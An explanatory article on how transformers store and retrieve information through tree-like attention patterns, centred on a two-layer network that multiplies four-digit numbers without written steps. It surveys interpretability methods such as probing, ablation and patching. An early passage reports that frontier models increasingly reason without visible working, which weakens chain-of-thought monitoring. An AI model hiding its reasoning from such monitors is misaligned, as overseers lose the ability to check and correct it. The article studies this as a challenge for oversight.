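# Tree-like attention patterns in transformers: how networks store and retrieve information over long distances

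## How attention moves information, and what it means to find a tree

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits, symbols) and, in most language models, predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it. The transformer's central operation is attention, which lets the computation at one position use information from other positions, however far away they are.

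Many questions need several such draws. A middle digit of the product of two long numbers depends on many pairs of digits. The answer to "who employs the sister of the man who wrote the letter?" may depend on facts that lie pages apart, and the man must be found before his sister can be looked up. A transformer can handle such questions in stages. In one layer, it gathers information from a few tokens at a time and stores each result at some position. In later layers, it retrieves those results and combines them. If we graph these draws with the tokens at the bottom and the answer at the top, they branch like a tree. Researchers have found such trees in some trained networks and looked for them without success in others.

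All of this happens in vectors inside the network before it writes any output, which makes it somewhat important for AI safety. People who oversee AI systems rely on the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, and a tree of attention doesn't appear there. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as one of several ways in which oversight is getting harder. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's figures, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested had reached about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026),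 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. Neither group traced the computation to attention trees. Researchers have traced such trees only in much smaller networks, which show what unwritten working can look like.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. A layer's output stays in the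 stream unless a later layer cancels it. An attention head typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so several heads can write to the same position without interfering with one another.

In a standard transformer layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes from it a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the matrices $W$ come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the output that the head adds to the stream at $i$, are

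$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask of a language model, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

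Suppose a head with $d_k = 4$ attends from the last token in the sequence "7", "3", "=". Its query matches the keys of both digits equally well and the key of "=" not at all. The value vectors record the first digit in one slot and the second digit in another.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.468 | (7, 0) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.468 | (0, 3) |
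| = | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (3.28, 1.40), which $W_O$ then writes into the stream at "=". That position now carries information about both digits, although neither occurred there. Once its weights are fixed, a head only adds, so the feed-forward network or later layers must compute a product such as 7 × 3 = 21. If all three dot products had been zero, each weight would have been one third, and the head would have output a plain average of the values.

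### Where a head reads, and what it copies

A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, while its values and output matrix determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. One can record a head's attention weights, freeze them, and study what the head moves as a linear function. The separation also causes errors. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it copies from "keep" promotes both "mind" and "bay", regardless of which word it attended from.

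With two layers, one head can depend on another, and the simplest case is the induction head. Suppose a text has used the name "Elinor Vance" once and now reaches "Elinor" again. In the first layer, a head copies each token's identity into the stream at the next position, so the position of "Vance" also records "Elinor". In the second layer, a head at the new "Elinor" forms its query from "Elinor" and compares it with keys built from what the first head wrote. The best match is at "Vance", so the head copies "Vance" and the network predicts it as the next token.

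The mechanism doesn't depend on knowing names, so it also works on random tokens, which researchers use to detect induction heads. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes the usual score. Researchers give the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and average the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A model with a single layer cannot form induction heads because it has no earlier head to prepare the keys.

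The second head's attention pattern shows a line from "Elinor" back to "Vance", but it doesn't show the first head, without which the second would have nothing to match. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence K-composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's queries. In V-composition, the later head copies information that the earlier head has already moved, so the attention weights multiply along the route. If the later head gives weight 0.5 to a middle position, and the earlier head at that position gave weight 0.4 to some token, the token's weight by that route is 0.2.

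A tree that carries results upward needs this last kind of relay, usually with a feed-forward step in between. In the small attention-only model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the relayed terms hardly affected performance, while K-composition made the induction heads possible. A transformer can relay stored results, but researchers have to show case by case that a given network does.

The weights alone give some hints about how information can move through a transformer. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every eligible pair of components in seven language models by how closely the directions in which the earlier component writes align with those from which the later one reads. The strongest links between heads included the known induction circuits, and ablating one closely linked group of heads destroyed 94.7% of a model's copying from context. The scores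 show which channels the weights permit, but not whether information passes along them on a particular input.

### What counts as an attention tree

The term "attention tree" comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to the reads a two-layer network uses to multiply four-digit numbers. The idea generalises easily if each position at each layer is treated as a node. An arrow runs from position $j$ to position $i$ one layer up whenever a head at $i$ gives substantial weight to $j$. Another runs from each position to itself one layer up, because the residual stream carries its contents forward. The attention tree for an output consists of every node with a path of arrows to that output. Strictly, this is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, because two later reads may use the same stored result. "Substantial" also needs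 a threshold, because softmax gives every unmasked position some weight, so any drawing of a tree leaves out many weak connections.

Attention moves information through three operations, which a toy task can illustrate. The network reads four digits and an equals sign, and must multiply the difference between the first two digits by the difference between the last two. For "7 3 5 2 =", the answer is (7 − 3) × (5 − 2) = 12.

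- **Compute.** In layer 1, a head at "3" fetches the 7, and the feed-forward network there forms the difference, 4. At "2" the same thing happens with the 5, giving 3.
- **Store.** The two differences stay in the residual streams at "3" and "2". Those positions are now cache sites.
- **Retrieve.** In layer 2, heads at "=" read both sites, and the feed-forward network multiplies what they bring.

The causal mask limits where a result can be stored. The first difference cannot be stored at "7", because "7" comes before the "3" and cannot attend to it. Depth limits when a result is available. Heads can read what layer 1 stores only from layer 2 on, and two heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output. A cache site can be a token whose content the task needs, as it is here. It can also be a token whose content the task does not need, such as a punctuation mark, in which case it is called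 a register token.

How many inputs can a tree join? Let $r_\ell$ be the largest number of input tokens that a result can depend on after $\ell$ layers. Before any layer has run, each position knows only its own token, so $r_0 = 1$. If each layer combines two earlier results at a position, then $r_\ell \le 2r_{\ell-1}$, and after $L$ layers

$$r_L \le 2^L .$$

If each layer combines two results from the layer before, three layers can join up to 8 inputs and ten layers up to 1,024. They reach these limits only if the two results never share an input. A chain that adds one new token per layer would join only 11 tokens after ten layers. If each layer combines four results instead of two, five layers are enough for 1,024 inputs.

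One head can spread its attention over a thousand tokens in a single layer, so the count describes a strategy, not a limit on how far a transformer can reach. But the head returns only an average of those tokens. The digits 7, 3, 5, 2 have the same average as 5, 3, 7, 2, though the toy task gives 12 for the first sequence and 10 for the second. Vaswani and colleagues described this loss of resolution as a drawback of attention's reach, and gave each layer several heads to counteract it. With enough heads, each fetching one token, and a wide feed-forward network, a single layer could solve the toy task. So a tree is one option among several, at least when there are few inputs. Establishing how much depth a task strictly requires takes a theorem, and such theorems exist for some tasks, such as following a chain of references.

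Engineers can also build a hierarchy into a network. In a network of dilated convolutions, each layer combines positions at fixed distances, and these distances grow from layer to layer, so the number of layers needed to connect two tokens grows only logarithmically with sequence length. Some systems for long documents build a tree into the attention itself. In both cases the structure is there before training starts, so finding it reveals nothing about what the network learned. Ordinary attention lets every position use information from every earlier one, so if training has reduced those possible connections to a sparse tree, the tree is something the network learned.

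### Evidence from watching the network

Most claims of a tree start from attention maps, the tables of weights $a_{ij}$ for each head. These maps show which positions a head could have drawn on, but not how much it took from each, because heads often attend by default to a token, such as the first in the text, whose value vector is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. Averaging maps over many inputs can also hide a tree. Bai and colleagues averaged theirs over 1,000 multiplications, which is harmless when the relevant digits always sit in the same places, but would blur a tree that changes with the input.

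A linear probe tests what a position contains. The researcher records the vectors $h$ at one position over many inputs and fits a single vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is as close as possible to a quantity of interest, such as the difference 4 in the toy task. If the fit also holds on new inputs, the quantity is present there in a form that a later layer could easily read, but the probe doesn't show whether any later layer does read it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, notes in a section heading that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Comparing networks helps interpret a probe's result. When Bai and colleagues ran the same probe on a network that had failed to learn multiplication, the probe's errors were much larger.

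In an input swap, the researcher replaces one token, leaves the rest alone, and records the change in the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each possible output before softmax turns them into probabilities. This gives causal evidence about whether the token affects the output, but doesn't show how the information gets there. If changing the 7 alters the answer, the network uses the 7, but it may do so through a cache site or by reading the token directly in the last layer.

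### Evidence from changing internal values

Ablation replaces a component's output and measures how much the network's performance suffers, and the result depends heavily on the replacement. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation inserts its output on another input. According to an appendix of *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zeros are the simplest choice but usually give later layers inputs unlike any in training, whereas resampling is probably the most principled because every substitute is a value the component actually produces. Averages can be just as unnatural as zeros. If a head writes +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, its mean is 0, which it never writes.

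It is easy to read too much into a drop in performance after an ablation. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines this problem in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 heads. To support a causal claim, the drop should be larger than the drop from removing random heads or other heads in the same layer, and it should be measured on data that wasn't used to choose the head. Accuracy must also start above its minimum, or no ablation can lower it. Steady performance after an ablation also proves little, since other heads may compensate for the missing one. The paper *The Hydra Effect* is named after this self-repair.

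Activation patching puts something specific in place of the original value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the internal values. The corrupted run takes "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single component's value copied over from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information which matters for the answer. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The usual score is the normalised logit difference,

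$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean behaviour. With differences of +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

This suits cache sites well. In the toy task, one would run "9 3 5 2 =", whose answer is 18, and copy the vector stored at "3" after layer 1 into a run on "7 3 5 2 =". If the network relies on that site for the first difference, the output should change from 12 to 18, even though the input still begins with 7.

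The results of patching depend heavily on how it is done. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens suggested that factual recall was concentrated around layer 16, but replacing the subject with a similar one made this peak two to five times weaker. They prefer replacement because noise may push the network into states it never normally enters. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. Even a patch that changes the network's behaviour can mislead about how the network normally works. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of a vector changed behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway.

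Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from a diagram of what each part of the network supposedly computes. They then replace internal values with values from other inputs, wherever the diagram implies that the replacement should make no difference. If a component supposedly registers only whether a number is even, then its value on any other even number should serve equally well; the example is from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). Parts that the diagram leaves out get values from inputs picked at random. The score is the share of performance that survives,

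$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error and the baseline is the error when the network's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. If the intact model has a loss of 0.2, the baseline 2.2 and the scrubbed model 0.6, the hypothesis recovers 1.6/2.0, or 80%.

In the toy task, scrubbing would replace the value of the cache site at "3" with its value from an input that begins "6 2", whose difference is also 4. The answer should stay at 12. If the last layer also reads the original 7 directly, the mismatch would tend to spoil the answer and expose a gap in the diagram. But a site that held both raw digits and left the subtraction to the next layer would also pass this test, because causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that imply the same outputs under every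 swap. A false hypothesis can also pass when the swaps improve the model's performance on some inputs and harm it on others, so that the effects cancel in the average.

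## Multiplying four-digit numbers: partial products stored and read back

Attention trees got their name from a network that multiplies two four-digit numbers and outputs only the answer. It has two layers with four heads each. Bai and colleagues trained it from scratch on 80,800 multiplications, and it solved all 1,000 problems in the test set. Memorization alone cannot explain this score, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and training covered only about one in a thousand.

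Two layers are few for this task. Long multiplication on paper takes sixteen single-digit products, which are then added column by column with carries. Bai and colleagues chose a model this small because it was the simplest design for which their training method succeeded and ordinary training on questions and answers failed. It is also small enough for a person to look at every attention head.

### Working that disappears during training

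The training method is implicit chain of thought (ICoT). In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) observe that written steps help a model in two ways. They show it during training how to get from the question to the answer, and they serve as scratch paper when it later answers a question. ICoT keeps the first benefit but removes the second, so the network has to hold intermediate results in its internal vectors.

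The example is 12 × 34. All numbers are written with their digits reversed, so the units come first, as in multiplication by hand. The working consists of 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, and the answer is their sum, 408.

| Stage | Working that the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
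| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Each stage deletes one more token from the front of the working and trains the model on what is left. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the working and $y$ the answer, then after $s$ deletions training minimises

$$-\log P(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

Bai and colleagues deleted eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data), as Deng and colleagues had done. In Deng and colleagues' data, the working for a four-digit problem has 46 tokens, so at that pace it is gone within six epochs. The small network's training converged after thirteen epochs.

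Deng and colleagues also tried deleting the working from the back, and the results on seven-digit numbers were much worse. They suspect that the model runs out of positions in which to do the deleted steps internally. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so a model that loses the last steps first has only the few positions between the remaining working and the answer in which to do them, whereas a model that loses the first steps first can spread them over the whole question. If that is right, deleting from the front pushes a network towards storing results at the positions of the question's digits, where Bai and colleagues found some of the cache sites.

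Training with this method is unstable. It failed when Deng and colleagues removed sixteen tokens per epoch instead of eight, and of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, just one learned the task. But when training succeeded, GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit multiplication without writing any steps.

The working used in ICoT isn't laid out as a tree, though. For 8331 × 5015, the working that Bai and colleagues deleted goes row by row: 8331 × 5 = 41,655, then 8331 × 10 = 83,310 with a running total of 124,965, then a row of zeros, then 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000. A network that had learned to do this routine internally would compute whole rows one after another. The attention maps instead show the network reading single pairs of digits, so it seems to have developed the tree on its own. Tree-shaped working doesn't seem to help either.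 When Deng and colleagues rewrote the working for nine-digit multiplication as a binary tree, accuracy was 95%, slightly lower than with the usual format.

### The running value behind each digit

Number the digits from the right, starting at zero. For 8331 that gives $a_0 = 1$, $a_1 = 3$, $a_2 = 3$ and $a_3 = 8$, and for 5015 it gives $b_0 = 5$, $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$ and $b_3 = 5$. The answer has digits $c_0$ to $c_7$. Column $k$ collects every product $a_i b_j$ whose positions add up to $k$:

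$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

with $r_{-1} = 0$. Here $s_k$ is the column's own sum and $r_k$ the carry it passes on. The running value $\hat{c}_k$ is the number a person has in mind at column $k$ just before writing down its last digit and carrying the rest.

| $k$ | Products in the column | $s_k$ | Carry in | $\hat{c}_k$ | $c_k$ | Carry out |
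|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The network writes the $c_k$ column from top to bottom, 5 6 9 9 7 7 1 4, which is 41,779,965 backwards.

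Only three products belong to the hundreds column, but the hundreds digit $c_2$ also depends on products in lower columns, through carries. If 8331 becomes 8337, the units column gives 35, the tens column 22 + 3 = 25, and the hundreds column 18 + 2 = 20, so $c_2$ goes from 9 to 0 even though only the units digit of the input changed. In general, $c_k$ can depend on every product $a_i b_j$ with $i + j \le k$, which is one product for $c_0$, six for $c_2$ and all sixteen for $c_6$.

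A person gets around this with the carry, which summarizes everything to the right in one number. The network can't do quite the same with only two layers. It computes $\hat{c}_1$ at the position that predicts $c_1$, and if the value is ready only after the second layer, no attention head at a later position can fetch it, because there is no third layer. Later positions can still read the digit the network wrote, so at the hundreds column it has to recompute the carry from the products, with $c_1$ as a hint. For example, if the network estimates $\hat{c}_1$ at roughly 14 and the digit it wrote was 6, the true value must be 16 and the carry 1. Whether the trained network uses the hint this way is an open question, but the depth limit explains why a tree for $c_2$ has to include the products of the lower columns as well.

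### The tree for the hundreds digit

The network receives the symbols in this order: 1 3 3 8, a multiplication sign, 5 1 0 5, some separators, and then the answer digits as it produces them. According to Bai and colleagues, a first-layer head attends sparsely, to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores that information at its own position. In their tree for $c_2$, these storage positions, or cache sites, are $b_0$, $b_2$ and $c_0$. Second-layer heads at the position that predicts $c_2$ read from those sites and so obtain all the digits needed for the hundreds column.

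The causal mask sets the earliest position at which the network can store each product.

| Product | Value | Column it belongs to | Earliest possible cache site |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0 b_0$ | 5 | units | $b_0$ |
| $a_1 b_0$ | 15 | tens | $b_0$ |
| $a_0 b_1$ | 1 | tens | $b_1$ |
| $a_2 b_0$ | 15 | hundreds | $b_0$ |
| $a_1 b_1$ | 3 | hundreds | $b_1$ |
| $a_0 b_2$ | 0 | hundreds | $b_2$ |

At $b_0$ the network has processed the whole first number but only one digit of the second, so of the six products, this position can hold only $a_0 b_0$, $a_1 b_0$ and $a_2 b_0$. The other three involve $b_1$ or $b_2$, and within this tree they must come from $b_2$ or $c_0$. By $c_0$ the network has processed the entire question, so it could store the product of any pair of digits there.

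The learned tree, which has one of its cache sites in the answer itself, is less regular than the design a programmer would probably have chosen. In that design, with four heads per layer, the position of each digit $b_j$ could store its products with $a_0$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, one per head. Four positions would then hold all sixteen products, and the model could retrieve the ones it needed for each answer digit.

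Bai and colleagues call the pattern a binary tree because the first-layer reads join digits two at a time. Some stored results are worth reading more than once. For example, the product $a_1 b_0$ belongs to the tens column but can affect every later digit of the answer through carries, so recomputing it each time would be wasteful.

Attention can add up the columns in the second layer with little extra computation. Suppose a head gives equal weight to three sites from which it can read the values 15, 3 and 0. Its weighted average is 6, which the output matrix can multiply by 3 to give the column sum, 18. A weighted sum can't reduce a total such as 19 to its last digit, 9, so the second feed-forward network has to do that. The simplest arrangement would put the products in the first layer's feed-forward network, the column sums in the second layer's heads and the last digits in the second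 feed-forward network. Attention maps alone can't confirm that the network divides the work this way.

### A weighted sum is not yet a product

Bai and colleagues write that the attention heads implement the partial products. Taken literally, a head can't do that. Say it gives weight $\alpha$ to a digit $i$ of the first number and the remaining $1 - \alpha$ to a digit $j$ of the second. Let $A_i$ and $B_j$ be the vectors it copies from them. Its output is then

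$$\alpha A_i + (1 - \alpha) B_j .$$

The hundred combinations of digits give a hundred output points. Each choice of $i$ gives a small copy of the shape that the ten $B$ vectors make, and the ten copies are arranged in the shape of the $A$ vectors. Geometers call this a Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums of one point from one set and one point from another.

A sum of this kind has no interaction between its two parts. For any quantity $f$ that can be read linearly from the head's output, $f(3,5) - f(3,2) - f(1,5) + f(1,2)$ is always zero, because each digit's contribution is added once and subtracted once. For the product of the two digits, the same expression gives 15 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 6. Adding more heads doesn't create an interaction, because adding several such sums gives another sum of the same kind. Some interaction would appear inside the head only if the attention weight $\alpha$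 changed with the digits.

So the multiplying has to happen in the feed-forward network, which can compute nonlinear functions as well as sums. One way to compute a product from sums and squares is the identity $ab = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2\right]$, which for 3 and 5 gives (64 − 9 − 25)/2 = 15. Squaring is a nonlinear function of one variable, and feed-forward networks approximate such functions easily. Nobody has shown that this network uses that identity, and it could instead learn the products of the hundred digit pairs more or less one by one.

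*Assign and Add* (2026) describes the same split in a network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. In the second layer, the position of the equals sign attends strongly to the two operands. The study compares the vector that enters the feed-forward network with the plain sum of what the head copies from each operand. It attributes the modular step to the copying and the feed-forward network together, both of which act after the attention weights are computed.

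This works only if pairs of digits with different products land on different points, which depends on how the network encodes digits. If it placed them along a straight line and weighted both numbers equally, 2 and 6 would land on the same point as 3 and 5, and the feed-forward network could not distinguish a product of 12 from one of 15.

### Digits on a prism

The network that Bai and colleagues studied doesn't rely on a straight line. They describe each digit $n$ with waves of a few fixed frequencies, a Fourier basis:

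$$\Phi(n) = \left[\,1,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\ (-1)^n\,\right].$$

The slower wave places the ten digits around a circle like the hours on a clock. This separates 2 and 6 from 3 and 5, but under equal weights it creates a new collision, because 1 and 6, 2 and 7, and 3 and 8 are opposite pairs that all average to the centre. The faster wave goes round twice, so $n$ and $n + 5$ land on the same one of five points. The pair 1 and 6 now averages to one of these points, and 2 and 7 to another. The last term is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones.

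The five corners and the last term together form a pentagonal prism, which the UChicago Data Science Institute highlights in its account of the work. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and an edge joins each digit to the one five away from it.

To measure how well the waves fit, Bai and colleagues took ten numbers at a time, one per digit, from three places in the network and calculated the share of variance that the six terms explain (R²). The median R² was 0.84 for the digit embeddings (the vectors that represent digits at the network's input), 0.95 for the output weights of the last feed-forward network and 0.99 for the final hidden states.

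With six adjustable terms, a fit to ten random numbers would explain about 56% of their variance on average. Digits placed on a straight line, at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, would score 0.84, the same as the embeddings, so the embedding figure alone is weak evidence for waves over an ordinary number line. The two higher figures are more convincing, but they are not independent of the first, because Bai and colleagues obtained them by projecting the weights and hidden states onto those same embeddings. Bai and colleagues also report perfect fits after adding the two missing frequencies, but the fit then has ten independent terms, which can match any ten numbers exactly.

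None of this undermines the main explanation, because the mechanism only needs a code that distinguishes the relevant pairs. The geometry shows that the network has such a code available, but not that its answers depend on the prism.

### How well the evidence supports the tree

Three kinds of evidence stand behind the mechanism, and they support different parts of it.

Bai and colleagues used digit swaps to test which input digits causally affect each answer digit. For each pair of input and answer digits, they took 1,000 samples, changed the input digit and recorded how the scores for the answer digit changed. If a network multiplies correctly, the scores for the hundreds digit should change with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, as they did when 8331 became 8337, but not with $a_3$. The network trained with ICoT showed the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires, but input swaps don't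 reveal how the information travels through the network.

The probes recover the running value $\hat{c}_k$ from the network's internal vectors. This is more informative than recovering the answer digit. For the hundreds column of 8331 × 5015, the probe should return 19 rather than 9, even though writing the 9 doesn't require the 1. The presence of the 1 suggests that the network forms the full sum before reducing it to its last digit, much as one does by hand. However, a probe shows only that the value is present, not that the network uses it.

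The evidence for the tree's specific reads and cache sites comes from averaged attention maps. The appendix of the September 2025 paper includes the maps for all eight answer digits, so a reader can draw the other trees too. This evidence is only observational, since the paper reports no ablations of individual heads or edges in the tree.

The network has only eight heads, so removing them one at a time would be a small experiment. Activation patching would be more informative. One could run the network on 8431 × 5015, where $a_2$ is 4 instead of 3, save the vector at $b_0$ after the first layer, and copy it into a run on 8331 × 5015. If the network takes $a_2 b_0$ from that site, the hundreds column becomes 20 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 24 and $c_2$ should change from 9 to 4. If $c_2$ stays at 9, $a_2 b_0$ must reach the answer from somewhere else.

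A second network trained by Bai and colleagues gives a specific reason to worry about other routes. It is the same size but was trained with an additional training signal instead of ICoT. Its attention maps contain a similar tree, but also a second-layer head that attends directly to all the necessary digits at once. That network may rely on the tree entirely, partly or hardly at all, and the maps don't show which. No head in the ICoT network's maps does this as clearly, but faint attention spread over many positions could have a similar effect and would hardly be visible in an averaged map.

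### Removing heads from other arithmetic networks

Among other studies that ablate heads in networks that multiply, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures, in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. Their network has one layer with three heads, multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit, and writes the answer in reverse. They replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and measured the loss separately on examples of three subtasks: multiplying two digits, computing a carry, and using a carry that produces another.

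| Head removed | Loss on single-digit products | Loss on carries | Loss on carries that go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each head is crucial for a different subtask. This is better evidence that the heads specialise than one large drop would be, because the other two heads serve as a comparison for the third and rule out the possibility that removing any head does equal damage. The paper labels the smaller losses minor, but they are large enough to show that the heads aren't separate modules. On the usual logarithmic scale, a loss of 1.258 means that the network typically gives the right digit a probability of about 28%, compared with nearly 100% before the head was removed.

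Guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of about 2.3, so a loss above 5 means the network confidently predicted wrong digits. Part of this loss may therefore come from the unnatural averages.

The one-layer network does not test an attention tree, because it has no later layer to read what the first one stored. Its heads fetch neighbouring digits directly to the position where they are used, and one feed-forward network combines them, so there is one level of branches and no cache site. Qiu and colleagues also trained deeper networks, which reached 99.9% accuracy on products of two multi-digit numbers when the answer digits were reversed. This setup is much closer to the one Bai and colleagues studied, but the ablation figures are only for the one-layer network.

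An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that the three heads in the one-layer design attend to three adjacent digits at a time. This limits the design because a carry that runs through several columns, as in 47134 × 9 = 424206, needs at least four. Reversing the answer raised accuracy for three heads from 89.8% to 99.3%, because the network could then read back digits it had already written, using the output to store what the single layer could not.

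Addition networks show why a head's role should not be inferred from its attention pattern alone. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reports that in a five-digit addition network with three heads, removing any one head raised the loss. In a network with four heads, two had the same attention pattern, but removing one of them still raised the loss. The two heads seem to split a single task.

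*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examined two late attention heads in a large language model. When translated into scores for possible next tokens, their outputs favoured the correct result of an arithmetic problem more often than those of any other late head. Removing either head left accuracy at 100%, though other heads may have compensated. In this case, the heads' attention also hinted that they might not be needed, since it went mostly to the marker that opens the text and hardly to the numbers.

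The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the head's output. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), setting one head's output to zero in a Gemma model lowered accuracy on an arithmetic reasoning task by 19.4 percentage points, while setting it to its average lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. The two methods agreed much more closely for whole groups of heads. An ablation of Bai and colleagues' eight heads would be weak evidence unless results were reported for at least two replacements.

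*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) used a cruder test to find when a network stops reading from earlier tokens. It switched off attention in every layer from some starting point to the end while the model added three-digit numbers. Accuracy collapsed when the starting point was layer 16 or earlier, but hardly changed when it was layer 17 or later. By layer 17, everything the model needed had arrived at the last token, and the remaining layers worked on it there. If Llama-3 uses an attention tree for addition, its last read happens no later than layer 16, but this test can't show the tree's earlier branches.

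### Moving a carry from one multiplication to another

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) come closest to a causal test of a cache site in four-digit multiplication, using patching. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, they trained six-layer networks with four heads per layer on a million problems, without ICoT. The digits were in normal order, separated by spaces. The best of three runs got 89% of answers exactly right. The network predicts each answer digit from the space just before it, so that space is a natural place to prepare the digit.

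They tested whether the vector at that space stores the carry, and whether the network uses it, by copying the vector from one multiplication into another. The two problems had the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries. In the thousands column of 8331 × 5015, for example, the products add up to 48 and the incoming carry is 1, so the digit is 9. If the copied vector comes from a problem whose thousands column also adds up to 48 but receives a carry of 6, the network should write a 4.

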